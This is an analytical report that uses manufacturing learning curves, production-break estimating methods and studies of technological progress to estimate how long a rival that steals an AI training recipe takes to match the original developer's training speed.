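# Estimating from learning curves how long a stolen AI training recipe leaves a rival behind

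## What a stolen training recipe contains and what a learning curve measures

A training recipe is the code, settings and written instructions a developer uses to train an AI model. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model, called its weights, until it performs well on a very large body of data. A single training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The recipe does not include the finished weights, the cluster of chips or the people who run it.

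A rival that steals only the recipe has a written account of how to train the model, but still has to train it. Its staff have never carried out the recipe on their own machines, so they will presumably be slower than the people who wrote it. Measuring how much slower would require published training logs from a rival known to have stolen a recipe, so the estimate has to come from somewhere else. One candidate is the learning curve, an old factory planning tool that describes how the time or cost of a unit of work falls as an organisation completes more units.

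### What the recipe contains

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest public account of what there is to steal. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment, and it sorts them by when a developer applies them. Some apply during the main training run, such as the model's architecture, the training algorithm and ways of cleaning data. Others apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers while it runs. The definition excludes chips, raw data and weights. It also excludes machine-learning knowledge that is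 already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

An insight can be anything from an idea explained in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. A complete recipe for a frontier model is surely near the large end of that range. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that the same recipe exists as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who copies files gets the code and the documents, so the delay comes from whatever only the developers knew.

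Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that average rate, a rival whose methods jump forward by a year needs about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. But the rival benefits only after a training run. Someone who steals a weight file can run the model at once, while someone who steals a recipe must first train a model, though they can perhaps use the recipe for several later models too. According to the RAND study, a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to execute it.

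Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much a theft would speed up such an actor. Their summary warns that theft or leakage could compress years of AI progress for an adversary, but they give no calculation to support this and state that they do not try to quantify the impact of particular thefts. That is reasonable for a study of defences, but it leaves the length of the delay open.

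Related research does not settle the question either. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists copying leading developers' innovations as one of three ways a developer with little computing power can become more efficient, and counts it as a way to catch up rather than to overtake. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a statistical study of 809 language models that separates the effect of computing power from progress shared across the field and from advantages specific to one company. A company-specific advantage in such a regression includes both secret techniques and the skill of the company's staff, but a thief can copy only the techniques. Some writers express a company's lead in months, as *How useful is the information you get* does for what insiders know before outsiders, but a lead over the public does not by itself show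 how far behind a rival with the stolen recipe would be.

### What stays behind with the staff

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing a task and have not written down or cannot fully write down. In AI training, much of it concerns runs that go wrong. During a run, staff watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should drift downwards. If the loss jumps, they have to decide whether to wait for it to settle, restart from an earlier saved copy of the model with some change, or abandon the run. Waiting too long wastes chip time, and so does stopping a run that would have recovered. A document can set a threshold for intervening, but staff learn to judge which jumps are harmless on a particular model by watching many runs, and that judgment is harder to write down.

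Failed attempts are a different kind of gap, because a company can record them. A recipe holds the settings that worked. Those the developer tried and dropped may survive in experiment logs, or only in the memory of whoever tried them. A rival that can follow the recipe exactly hardly needs them. It needs them when its own machines force it to change the recipe, because it can't tell which changes the original team already knew to be bad. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives some idea of how much work can lie behind a final recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its figure of $5.6 million for the computing power in the final run of its V3 model excluded earlier research and trial experiments, while outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. (The ratio between these figures means little, because one is a hardware bill and the other is the cost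 of a single run.) Stealing the experiment logs too would close much of this gap, so what a theft leaves behind depends on how much the victim wrote down.

Some of the work improves with practice, such as starting up a new cluster, finding the broken chip among thousands, and restarting a run after a crash. Oil refineries offer a fair comparison. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes how refinery crews shut down a processing unit for repairs and then bring it back into service. During a start-up, specialists check the instruments, extra craftsmen stand by for emergencies, and the regular crew routes flows and works the valves by hand until the automatic controls take over. At one refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the time needed to bring a cracking unit back fell by more than half over ten years. The owners presumably had operating manuals from the start. The improvement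 came partly from better procedures, which a thief could have copied at the end of the ten years, and partly from the crew's experience.

### What the rival is assumed to have

RAND's condition about computing power, data and engineers matters for any estimate, because a shortage of any of them causes its own delay. This report estimates only the delay from inexperience, so it assumes that the rival has comparable chips, electric power and data, and competent engineers who have not carried out this recipe before.

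Few real rivals will fit that description exactly. If a rival is short of hardware, the time it spends waiting for more adds to the delay from inexperience, or partly overlaps with that delay if its staff can practise on a smaller cluster in the meantime. This kind of estimate is therefore only one part of a forecast.

### Wright's law

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an aircraft changes as a factory makes more of them. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the vertical axis showed cost, or one component of it, and the horizontal axis showed the aircraft's number in the production sequence. The curves fell steeply and then flattened. When Wright redrew them on logarithmic scales, they looked like straight lines. This relationship is now called Wright's law, but he had little data for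 it. After years of collecting, he had fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another.

A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law:

T(n) = T1 × n^(−b)

Here T1 is the time (or cost) of the first unit, T(n) is the time of the nth unit, and b is the learning exponent, the steepness of the line. Dividing T(2n) by T(n) cancels T1 and n and leaves 2^(−b), so every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the time by the same factor, whether the factory goes from one aircraft to two or from fifty to a hundred. That factor is called the progress ratio, so b = −log2(progress ratio). The learning rate is one minus the progress ratio.

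Hirschmann reports that early studies of aircraft assembly found a progress ratio of about 80%, though the figure varies between industries. At 80% the learning rate is 20% and b is 0.322. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Between doublings, the formula gives 70 hours for the third unit and 48 for the tenth, which agrees with Hirschmann's remark that the tenth aircraft needed less than half the labour of the first.

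A higher progress ratio means slower learning, so a 90% curve (b = 0.152) is flatter than an 80% curve, and a "steep" learning curve is one on which people improve fast. Some sources define b with the opposite sign. *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, part of the cost-estimating guidance of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines b as ln(slope)/ln 2, where "slope" means the progress ratio. This makes b negative, so the formula has no minus sign but gives the same curve.

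A less harmless ambiguity concerns what T stands for. Mishina describes Wright's relation as one for the labour in each unit. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation* attributes to Wright a rule about the average of all units so far, and so does an older review, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The two readings share a formula and give quite different hours for a particular unit. With an 80% ratio and a first unit of 100 hours:

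| Unit | Hours if the law governs each unit | Hours if the law governs the running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 45 |
| 8 | 51 | 35 |

The last column shows 60 because two units averaging 80 hours take 160 hours in total, and the first took 100, which leaves 60 for the second. Anyone who borrows a progress ratio from a published study needs to check which reading the study used. From here on, T(n) means the time for the nth unit alone.

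The curve's shape suggests that inexperience matters most in the first few units. On the 80% curve, the time per unit drops by 20 hours between the first unit and the second, but by only about eleven minutes between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. A newcomer whose rival has already made fifty units is therefore far behind at its own first unit and much less so by its tenth. In AI training, where large runs are rare and expensive, both sides may still be on the steep part of the curve.

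### What the curve measures

Cumulative output is a stand-in for experience, and Mishina gives more than one account of whose experience it might be. In one, workers on the factory floor get better at their jobs. In another, engineers hear from the floor what is difficult to make and change the design or the process, which makes the task easier for workers of the same skill. A third account replaces output with elapsed time, on the view that people improve a process by thinking about it even when the production line is stopped. The difference matters for a theft because engineers' improvements tend to end up in drawings and procedures, or in AI in code and settings, which pass to the thief, while the skill workers gain through practice does not.

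Hirschmann insists that an industrial learning curve describes the combined effort of many people, including staff who deliberately look for improvements, and not just one worker's increasing manual speed. The Boston Consulting Group later extended the idea to overall cost. Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish this pattern from the older finding about labour hours. Many writers now use "learning curve" and "experience curve" interchangeably.

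The curve may not measure learning at all. Thompson (2012) observes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three explanations for the falling cost, and Thompson reads only one of them as unambiguously learning by the organisation. The other two fit economies of scale just as well, because a factory that makes more aircraft per month can spread machine setup time over more aircraft and divide the work more finely.

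Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle, which Mishina studied, shows how entangled these causes are. The first five aircraft of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A standard learning curve fits these data well, with hours falling about 28% for each doubling of cumulative output. But monthly deliveries had also risen, from 5 to a peak of 362, so it is hard to tell which of the two increases brought the hours down. The end of the programme is better evidence, because cumulative output, the formula's measure of experience, kept growing while Boeing cut monthly production. Hours per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944.

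Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American data from the Second World War to separate the effect of experience on costs from a trend that would have lowered them anyway, and found the two about equally important. If something similar holds for AI training, a learning curve that attributes all of a leader's improvement to experience overstates a rival's handicap. The estimate assumes the rival has a large cluster, so the rival already gets the benefits of scale. It also gets whatever improves for everybody with time, such as public software and more reliable chips. The only part of the fall in costs that the rival may have to repeat is the part that came from the leader's own practice.

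## Turning a learning curve into days of delay

Wright's law predicts the time per run from the number of runs completed. To estimate the delay, an analyst has to decide where on the curve a rival with a stolen recipe starts, then compare the rival's run times with the leader's.

No published estimate appears to convert a learning curve into days of delay for an AI training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) as a forecasting study that took a quantitative approach to the impact of theft. The nearest calculation is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economics paper about a pause in AI development. It calculates how long a following country needs to catch a leading one, but it uses an equation for the spread of ideas instead of a learning curve. The delays calculated in this section therefore rest on assumed inputs. They illustrate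 which inputs matter and are not forecasts for a real rival.

### A precedent from interrupted production

Cost analysts in American defence procurement have a similar problem when a production line stops for months and then restarts. Some workers have left and others have forgotten part of the job, but the drawings and most of the tools are still there. The first unit after the break therefore takes longer than the last unit before it, but not as long as the first unit ever built. George Anderlohr published a way to estimate the increase in 1969, and *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method* (Gillespie and Hamilton, 2011) reduced it to a single formula.

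Their example is a fictitious component whose first unit takes 10,000 hours of labour. The factory makes 15 units on a 90% curve, the last of which takes 6,626 hours, and then a labour dispute stops the line for six months. The analyst judges that the factory has lost 29% of its learning. It had learned to save 3,374 hours per unit, so it loses 979 of those hours, and the sixteenth unit takes 7,540 hours instead of 6,561. The sixth unit originally took about that long, so the analyst restarts the curve at unit six.

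A rival with a stolen recipe resembles a factory after a production break so severe that the whole staff left and only the paperwork and software survived. GAO uses a version of Anderlohr's method that divides learning among five categories. In its example, the weights are 30% for personnel, 20% for supervisors, 20% for continuity of production, 15% for tooling and 15% for methods. GAO notes that a break usually harms methods least if the factory has documented them. On these weights, if stolen code and documents fully replaced the methods and tooling but nothing else, the rival would keep 30% of the leader's learning. This is only an analogy, because the weights come from a factory example and GAO says they vary with the situation.

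Gillespie and Hamilton call the method a ballpark technique and think its result is good to one or two significant digits at most, because experts guess each of the losses and the slope of the curve is also uncertain. The same limit applies to a training delay, so a computed 95 days should be read as about three months.

### The delay on the first run

Suppose the leader has completed N − 1 runs and is starting run N on the day of the theft. The rival has completed none, but the recipe gives it a share s of the leader's experience, the transferred share. The rival's first run then sits at this position on the leader's curve:

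E0 = 1 + s(N − 1)

The rival starts at unit 1 if s = 0, with no benefit from the leader's runs, and at unit N if s = 1, level with the leader. For values of s in between, E0 is usually not a whole number, but the power law also works for fractions.

The idea of adding a discounted share of someone else's experience comes from economics. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory chip makers and defined each firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everybody else's. They acknowledge in a footnote that this treats other firms' output as a perfect substitute for a firm's own, at a discount. If s is 0.3, the rival learns exactly as much from ten of the leader's runs as from three of its own. That is a strong assumption when the rival is working from a stolen recipe, because a team may learn some things only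 by doing them, however many of the leader's runs went into the documents.

The first-run delay is the difference between the rival's time and the leader's:

First-run delay = T(E0) − T(N) = T(N) × [(N/E0)^b − 1]

T1, the time the leader's first run took, drops out of the second version, as it did for a doubling. *Statistical Methods for Learning Curves and Cost Analysis* (Goldberg and Touw, 2003) notes that it drops out for any two units. This helps because outsiders are more likely to learn how long a recent run took than how long a developer's first run took.

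For an illustration, let N be 8, let the leader's eighth run take 100 days, and let the progress ratio be 80%. The eighth run on this curve takes 51% of the time of the first, so a first run takes 195 days. A rival that gains no experience from the recipe also needs 195 days, which is a delay of 95 days. If s is 0.3, E0 is 3.1, the rival's first run takes 136 days and the delay is 36 days. (A value of 0.3 is close to what Irwin and Klenow estimated between chip makers, none of which had stolen a training recipe.) At other progress ratios the first-run delays are:

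| Progress ratio | Delay with s = 0 | Delay with s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 192 days | 63 days |
| 80% | 95 days | 36 days |
| 90% | 37 days | 16 days |

A transferred share of 30% removes well over half the delay in each row, because the leader learns the most from its early runs. On the 80% curve, 30% of the leader's experience provides 63% of the time the leader has saved. In the production-break method, the analyst instead states the loss as a share of time saved, and GAO's weights are percentages of this kind. A rival that kept 30% of the leader's time savings would save only 29 of the 95 days, leaving a delay of 67 days. The delay is therefore 36 days if the 30% is a share of experience and 67 days if it is a share of time saved, so anyone who asks experts for a percentage has to tell them which one to estimate.

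When s is above zero, the number of runs has a limited effect on the delay, because the ratio N/E0 approaches 1/s as N grows and never exceeds it. With s at 0.3 and an 80% curve, the delay on a 100-day run can't exceed 47 days, even if the leader has done hundreds of runs. With s at zero there is no such limit, and a leader on its sixteenth run would be 144 days ahead.

Small errors at the start of the curve matter here because one unit is a lot in a history of eight runs. Gillespie and Hamilton mention that analysts disagree about whether to measure lost learning from the last unit made or the next one, but they set the question aside because the answers differ by at most one unit, less than the uncertainty in the guesses. If the rival's engineers have already done one large run, and it counts fully as practice, the rival starts at 2 even when the recipe adds nothing, and the delay falls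 from 95 days to 56. Competent engineers have probably trained something before, so starting the rival at exactly 1 looks harsh.

The leader's first run may also have been slow for reasons that won't apply to the rival. Goldberg and Touw warn that the first production lot often includes one-off work, such as designing the process and building special tools, and that a curve fitted through it overstates learning. Analysts of naval shipbuilding almost always leave the first ship of a class out of their data for this reason. If a developer's first run was slow because its staff were still writing the training code, a rival that steals the code skips that work.

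### The time to reach the leader's old speed

A government might care less about the rival's first model than about the parity delay, which is the time until the rival can train models as fast as the leader could on the day of the theft. Each completed run adds one unit of experience, so the parity delay is the sum of the rival's run times as its experience rises from E0 to N.

On the 80% curve with s = 0, the rival must complete seven runs, which shorten from 195 days for the first to 104 for the seventh. Together they take about 944 days, or just over two and a half years, and the eighth run then takes 100 days. With s = 0.3, the rival needs five runs, which raise its experience from 3.1 to 8.1 and take about 588 days.

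These figures are many times the first-run delays of 95 and 36 days, although they come from the same curve. The first-run delay counts only the days by which the rival's run exceeds the leader's, while the parity delay counts every day of every run until the rival reaches parity. Seven runs would take 700 days even at the leader's speed, so the rival's slowness accounts for only 244 of the 944 days. The rival finishes a model at the end of each run, the first after 195 days.

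| Progress ratio | Parity delay, s = 0 | Of which slowness | Parity delay, s = 0.3 | Of which slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,155 days | 455 days | 651 days | 151 days |
| 80% | 944 days | 244 days | 588 days | 88 days |
| 90% | 802 days | 102 days | 539 days | 39 days |

The steepness of the curve changes the parity delay by less than half, although it changes the first-run delay about fivefold between the top and bottom rows when s is zero. The parity delay depends mainly on the number of runs and the length of each.

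This leads to a strange result when people learn very slowly. At a progress ratio of 99.9%, the rival's first run is hardly slower than the leader's eighth, but the calculated parity delay is still about 700 days, because the rival needs seven runs to close that negligible gap. Adding a tolerance mostly fixes this. If parity means coming within 10% of the leader's time, a rival with s = 0 reaches it after five runs and 730 days on the 80% curve, and after four runs and 488 days on the 90% curve. On the 99.9% curve, the rival is within 10% from the start.

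The calculation also assumes that the rival does its runs one after another without a pause. Gaps between runs would lengthen the parity delay, while doing runs in parallel would shorten it, though staff on one run can't use lessons from another that hasn't finished. If shorter practice runs teach as much as full ones, the rival could reach parity much sooner, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a run.

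### When the leader keeps learning

Both definitions compare the rival with the leader as it was on the day of the theft. A real leader would keep training models and get faster. Suppose it also does its runs back to back on the 80% curve, starting its eighth on the day of the theft. By day 944, when a rival with s = 0 has finished its seventh run, the leader has nearly finished its eighteenth, which takes 77 days. The rival's next run takes 100 days, so the gap in run time has shrunk from 95 days to 23.

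While both sides stay on the same curve and keep working, this gap shrinks towards zero but never closes. The leader always has more experience, but each extra run adds proportionally less to its total than to the rival's, so the ratio between their totals, which sets the ratio between their run times, moves towards one.

The rival doesn't gain on the leader in calendar time. With s = 0, it goes through the same sequence of run times as the leader did, so it reaches every speed 944 days later. The parity delay is therefore also the permanent calendar lag behind a leader that never stops. After enough runs, the rival can take hardly any longer per run than the leader while still trailing by two and a half years.

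Gan keeps similar quantities apart. In that model the capability gap is the distance between the two countries' AI systems, the calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. The follower advances by its own research at a speed a and by diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts with a gap of G0, the follower catches up in

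T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG0/a)

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because fewer of the leader's ideas remain for the follower to absorb, and closing the rest of the gap depends on the follower's own research. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind therefore takes twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted the model to them, so the twelve months is an input to the model rather than a finding.

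On the learning curve, by contrast, the lag equals the catch-up time, because the rival retraces the leader's path at the leader's original pace. The models also give different results when the leader keeps advancing. In a simplified version of Gan's model with constant speeds, the gap settles at a fixed size if the leader advances faster than the follower's own research, whereas on the learning curve the difference in run times keeps shrinking.

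Gan's equation suits a follower that continuously receives the leader's ideas. A rival that steals once gets one recipe and then learns only from its own practice. If the leader improves its recipe after the theft, the rival falls behind in methods as well as in skill, and the learning curve for carrying out the old recipe doesn't include the gap in methods.

### Time that experience cannot shorten

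However skilled its staff, a developer can't finish a run before its chips have done the arithmetic. Mislick (2016), in *Learning Curves*, a set of training slides for cost estimators, restricts the curve to recurring manufacturing work, with direct labour as the dominant factor, and excludes overhead. The computation in a training run recurs every time, but it resembles overhead in that practice does not shorten it. It needs a term of its own:

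T(n) = F + V × n^(−b)

F is the fixed computing time and V is the rest of the time in a first run. F is the same for both sides if they train the same model on comparable clusters, so it cancels when the leader's time is subtracted from the rival's:

First-run delay = [T(N) − F] × [(N/E0)^b − 1]

If 60 of the leader's 100 days are fixed, learning can shorten only the other 40. On the 80% curve, the 95-day delay becomes 38 days, and the 36-day delay becomes 14. The parity delay shrinks much less, from 944 days to 798 with s = 0 and from 588 to 535 with s = 0.3, because the rival has to wait through the fixed days in every run.

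An analyst can easily apply this correction twice by mistake. If the 80% came from fitting a curve to the total length of past runs, the data already include the fixed computing time. A first run then does take 195 days, and the delay stays at 95 days. The learnable part must have fallen from 135 days to 40, which implies a much steeper curve of about 67%. The 38-day figure is right only if the 80% describes the learnable part alone. Progress ratios from factories often refer to labour hours, so they suit the learnable part better than the whole run.

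The floor may be lower than 60 days. Some of a cluster's computing time goes into work that a crash later destroys, and a more experienced team may lose less work this way, so that time should be counted with the 40 days.

Forgetting can flatten a learning curve too. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a curve that levels off below full mastery because the learner forgets old material while learning new material. A developer that does only one or two large runs a year might well forget some lessons between them. Its useful experience would then be smaller than its count of runs, and a delay calculated from that count would be too long.

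### Experience or a lower starting time

So far this section has treated the theft as moving the rival along the leader's curve, as if the rival had done some of the leader's runs. The recipe might instead lower the whole curve. The rival would still start at unit 1, with no experience, but its first run would take less time because its methods are better. Irwin and Klenow's equation allows for both effects. In it, a firm's cost is a level specific to that firm multiplied by its experience raised to a power. They use the level to account for, among other things, the research a firm did before it started making a chip. A recipe is largely the product of research, so its effect seems to belong at least partly in the level.

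The two models can give the same length for the rival's first run but very different times to parity. For example, on the 80% curve without a fixed part, the first run could take 136 days in both models. If the recipe gave the rival experience (s = 0.3), its second run takes 124 days and it needs 588 days to reach parity. If the recipe lowered the starting time instead, the rival is at the steep beginning of its own curve, so its second run takes 109 days and its third takes 95. Because the third run is faster than the leader was at the time of the theft, the rival reaches parity after two runs, or about eight months.

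That is too favorable to the rival. If it keeps following this lowered curve, it will eventually need 31% less time per run than the leader, even though the leader has the same recipe and more practice. The mistake is to lower the rival's curve without accounting for how the leader got from 195 days to 100. If the final recipe explains the fall from 195 to 136, practice explains only the fall from 136 to 100, so the curve for practice alone is flatter, with a progress ratio of about 90%. The rival has to go down that curve from the beginning, which takes seven runs and nearly 800 days.

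This corrected version fits a recipe best, because it separates what the leader wrote down from what its staff can do. It also requires the most data. An analyst would need to know how much of the leader's improvement came from changes to the code and how much from practice with unchanged code, and that information is probably only in a developer's internal logs. The rival's early runs would be of limited help, because its second run would take 123 days under the corrected version and 124 if the recipe gave it experience, a difference too small to detect in practice. Under the uncorrected version, that run would take 109 days.

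## How steep manufacturing learning curves are

In the example with eight runs and no transferred experience, the first-run delay was 37 days at a progress ratio of 90% and 192 days at 70%. An analyst who can't see a developer's training logs has to use ratios from other industries. Researchers have published well over a hundred of these since the 1930s. They differ a good deal, and most of them probably overstate how much practice helps.

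### The published ratios

People most often quote the 80% slope from early airframe studies, but slopes varied more between aircraft than that single figure suggests. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1967 thesis by the US Air Force officer Vincent Colasuonno, describes an early dispute about this variation. A. B. Berghell compared four aircraft and concluded that their slopes did not differ significantly. K. A. Middleton studied other aircraft and found significant differences, and Colasuonno found nobody else in the literature who agreed with Berghell.

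Colasuonno also reports a test of borrowed slopes by Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND. Alchian used average curves, for the whole industry or for one type of aircraft, to predict the labour needed to build the first thousand aircraft of a model. His predictions were off by 25% on average, compared with 22% when he used curves fitted to the particular manufacturer's past performance. So an analyst who borrows an industry average loses little accuracy compared with one who has the manufacturer's own records, at least for aircraft. An error of this size matters more for a training delay, because the delay is the difference between two run times and is often smaller than either.

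Some of the variation comes from the organisation rather than the product. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews a 1945 study of American wartime shipbuilding, in which the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between ship types within a yard. The parity delay assumes that the rival learns at the leader's rate. If management has this much influence, the rival could learn faster or slower than the leader did, depending on how well it is run.

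In 1984, John Dutton and Annie Thomas gathered the best-known collection of ratios, 108 of them from 22 field studies. They run from about 55% to about 108%, and the most common value is near 81%. A ratio above 100% means that each unit took longer as output accumulated. In the delay formula, a ratio of 108% makes the first run of a rival with no experience 21 days shorter than the leader's eighth, which is absurd as a forecast. Ratios like this presumably come from factories where something else was getting worse while the staff gained practice. For example, *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann's article on refineries and factories, reports that labour per aircraft tends to rise at the end of a contract, when workers move to other lines, and jumps whenever a design change interrupts production.

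The business strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat compiled 97 academic studies of experience curves. Their slopes tend to lie between 60% and 90% and average about 85%, according to *Experience Curves In Manufacturing*, a summary by the consultancy Strategos. Because the average is near the top of the range, most of the slopes must be fairly flat. BCG, the consulting firm that named the experience curve, says costs typically fall 20 to 30% per doubling of cumulative output, a slope of 70 to 80%. The academic average is the safer estimate because BCG built much of its early business on the curve.

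### Work paced by people and work paced by machines

Hirschmann found steeper curves where people set the pace of the work and flatter ones where machines do, which explains part of the spread and bears directly on AI training. In aircraft manufacture, about three-quarters of the direct labour is assembly and the rest is machining, and an 80% curve is common. If the split is even, the curve is about 85%, and if only a quarter of the work is assembly, it is around 90%. He reasoned that people do the learning, so work that involves fewer people has less room to improve. Colasuonno reports that W. Z. Hirsch had found the same pattern in 1952 by comparing a manufacturer's departments.

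| Work | What the curve tracks | Progress ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Direct labour | 75.4% | Colasuonno, on Hirsch |
| Replacing parts during plant shutdowns | Time | 76% | Hirschmann |
| Building refinery cracking units | Investment cost | about 80% | Hirschmann |
| Machining | Direct labour | 87.1% | Colasuonno, on Hirsch |
| Running a cracking unit | Days per 100,000 barrels | about 90% | Hirschmann |

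A training run contains both kinds of work. The arithmetic runs at the speed of the chips, while people find faults, replace parts and decide when to restart. The last row of the table is probably the closest match for a whole run, because it tracks elapsed time in an expensive, highly automated plant with few staff. Refinery engineers sped up their units by improving whichever piece of equipment limited the flow, then moving on to the next. Progress slowed as fewer bottlenecks remained. Engineers tune a cluster in a similar way. The second row is a closer match for the repair work during a run.

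These two comparisons largely agree. Suppose, as before, that computation takes 60 of the leader's 100 days and staff can shorten only the other 40. If those 40 days followed an 80% curve over three doublings, the leader's first run would have taken 138 days. The fall from 138 to 100 is about 10% per doubling, so the run as a whole follows roughly a 90% curve. Applying a people-paced slope to the learnable part therefore gives a first-run delay of 38 days, and applying a machine-paced slope to the whole run gives 37.

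One weakness of the comparison is that most of the factory ratios are for hours of labour, while the delay is measured in calendar days. A team that halves the labour of a repair may not halve the time the cluster stands idle, because the team could still be waiting for a spare part.

### Experience and the passage of time

A factory's costs fall as it gains experience, but they also fall because suppliers' machines get better, researchers invent things elsewhere and the factory grows. Economists call this other progress exogenous, meaning that it doesn't depend on the factory's own accumulated output. Fitting a slope to costs treats the whole fall as the result of experience. Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that the data usually can't separate exogenous progress from learning, and that the learning exponent therefore tends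 to be too large.

His argument needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that output grows at a constant rate g per year. Cumulative output then grows at the rate g too. Let b be the true learning exponent and h the yearly rate at which costs fall for every other reason. The total rate of decline is

c = h + bg

An analyst who ignores h divides the decline in cost by the growth in cumulative output and gets

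fitted exponent = c/g = b + h/g

The error is h/g. It is positive whenever costs would have fallen without any learning, and it is larger when output grows slowly, because each doubling of output takes longer.

A factory might follow a 90% curve from practice alone, so that b is 0.152, while its cumulative output grows by 30% a year and its costs fall by another 5% a year for other reasons (both rates compound continuously). Fitting costs to cumulative output alone would give an exponent of 0.152 + 0.05/0.30, or 0.319, which is the exponent of an 80% curve. Cumulative output doubles every 2.3 years, and in that time practice multiplies costs by 0.90 and the other causes multiply them by 0.89, for a combined factor of 0.80. In the eight-run example, attributing the whole fall in costs to practice would raise the estimated delay from 37 days to 95.

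More data of the same kind would not help. With steady growth, a range of explanations fit the record equally well, and they separate only when growth changes:

| Progress ratio from experience | Other progress per year | Yearly fall in cost if output grows 30% | Yearly fall in cost if output grows 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 100% (no learning) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

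Nordhaus counts research, economies of scale and ideas from outside the industry as exogenous. That definition suits a stolen recipe fairly well, because a rival with the stolen files and a comparable cluster gets most of these without practising.

Demand makes the problem worse. When costs fall, prices usually fall too and customers buy more, so falling costs raise cumulative output. Nordhaus includes this effect by letting output growth depend on the rate at which prices decline. His equations can produce a steep learning curve even when no learning occurs. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for outside reasons, demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Output then grows by 10% a year, and the fitted exponent is 0.5, a progress ratio of 71%. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a similar result from a simulation by Thompson, in which costs depended only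 on time and random disturbances but the regressions still showed an effect of experience.

The bias can also be downward. If wages or material prices rise and the analyst doesn't correct for it, h is negative and the curve looks too flat. In Hirschmann's example from refinery construction, the cost of a cracking unit between 1942 and 1955 followed an 80% curve in constant dollars but a 94% curve in the dollars actually paid.

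When output grows steadily, a regression on both time and cumulative output can't separate their effects, because the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line in time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer review several studies that had this problem. In one study of renewable energy, adding a time trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience. In another, of defects at a car plant, the estimated effects of time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data.

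### What forecasting tests can show

Another test of the learning curve is whether it predicts later costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year, used each to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

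Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output, gave the best forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year whatever the output, was only slightly worse. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nagy and colleagues explain the similar results with Devendra Sahal's observation that if cost falls exponentially over time and cumulative output rises exponentially, Wright's law follows, with an exponent equal to the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of output growth. They found that output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that exponents calculated from the two rates closely matched the fitted ones.

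Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula by Nordhaus that combines experience and time. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, a sign that it was fitting noise, so they dropped it from the final comparison. A formula based only on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. They take this as a hint that cumulative output carries some information of its own.

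Good forecasts of this kind are little help in estimating the effect of a theft. They show that costs in an industry with steady growth will probably keep falling at their usual rate. But a rival starting at its first run breaks the steady relation between time and experience, and the two laws then give opposite answers. A newcomer with today's tools is as fast as the leader if only time matters, but starts from the beginning if only experience does.

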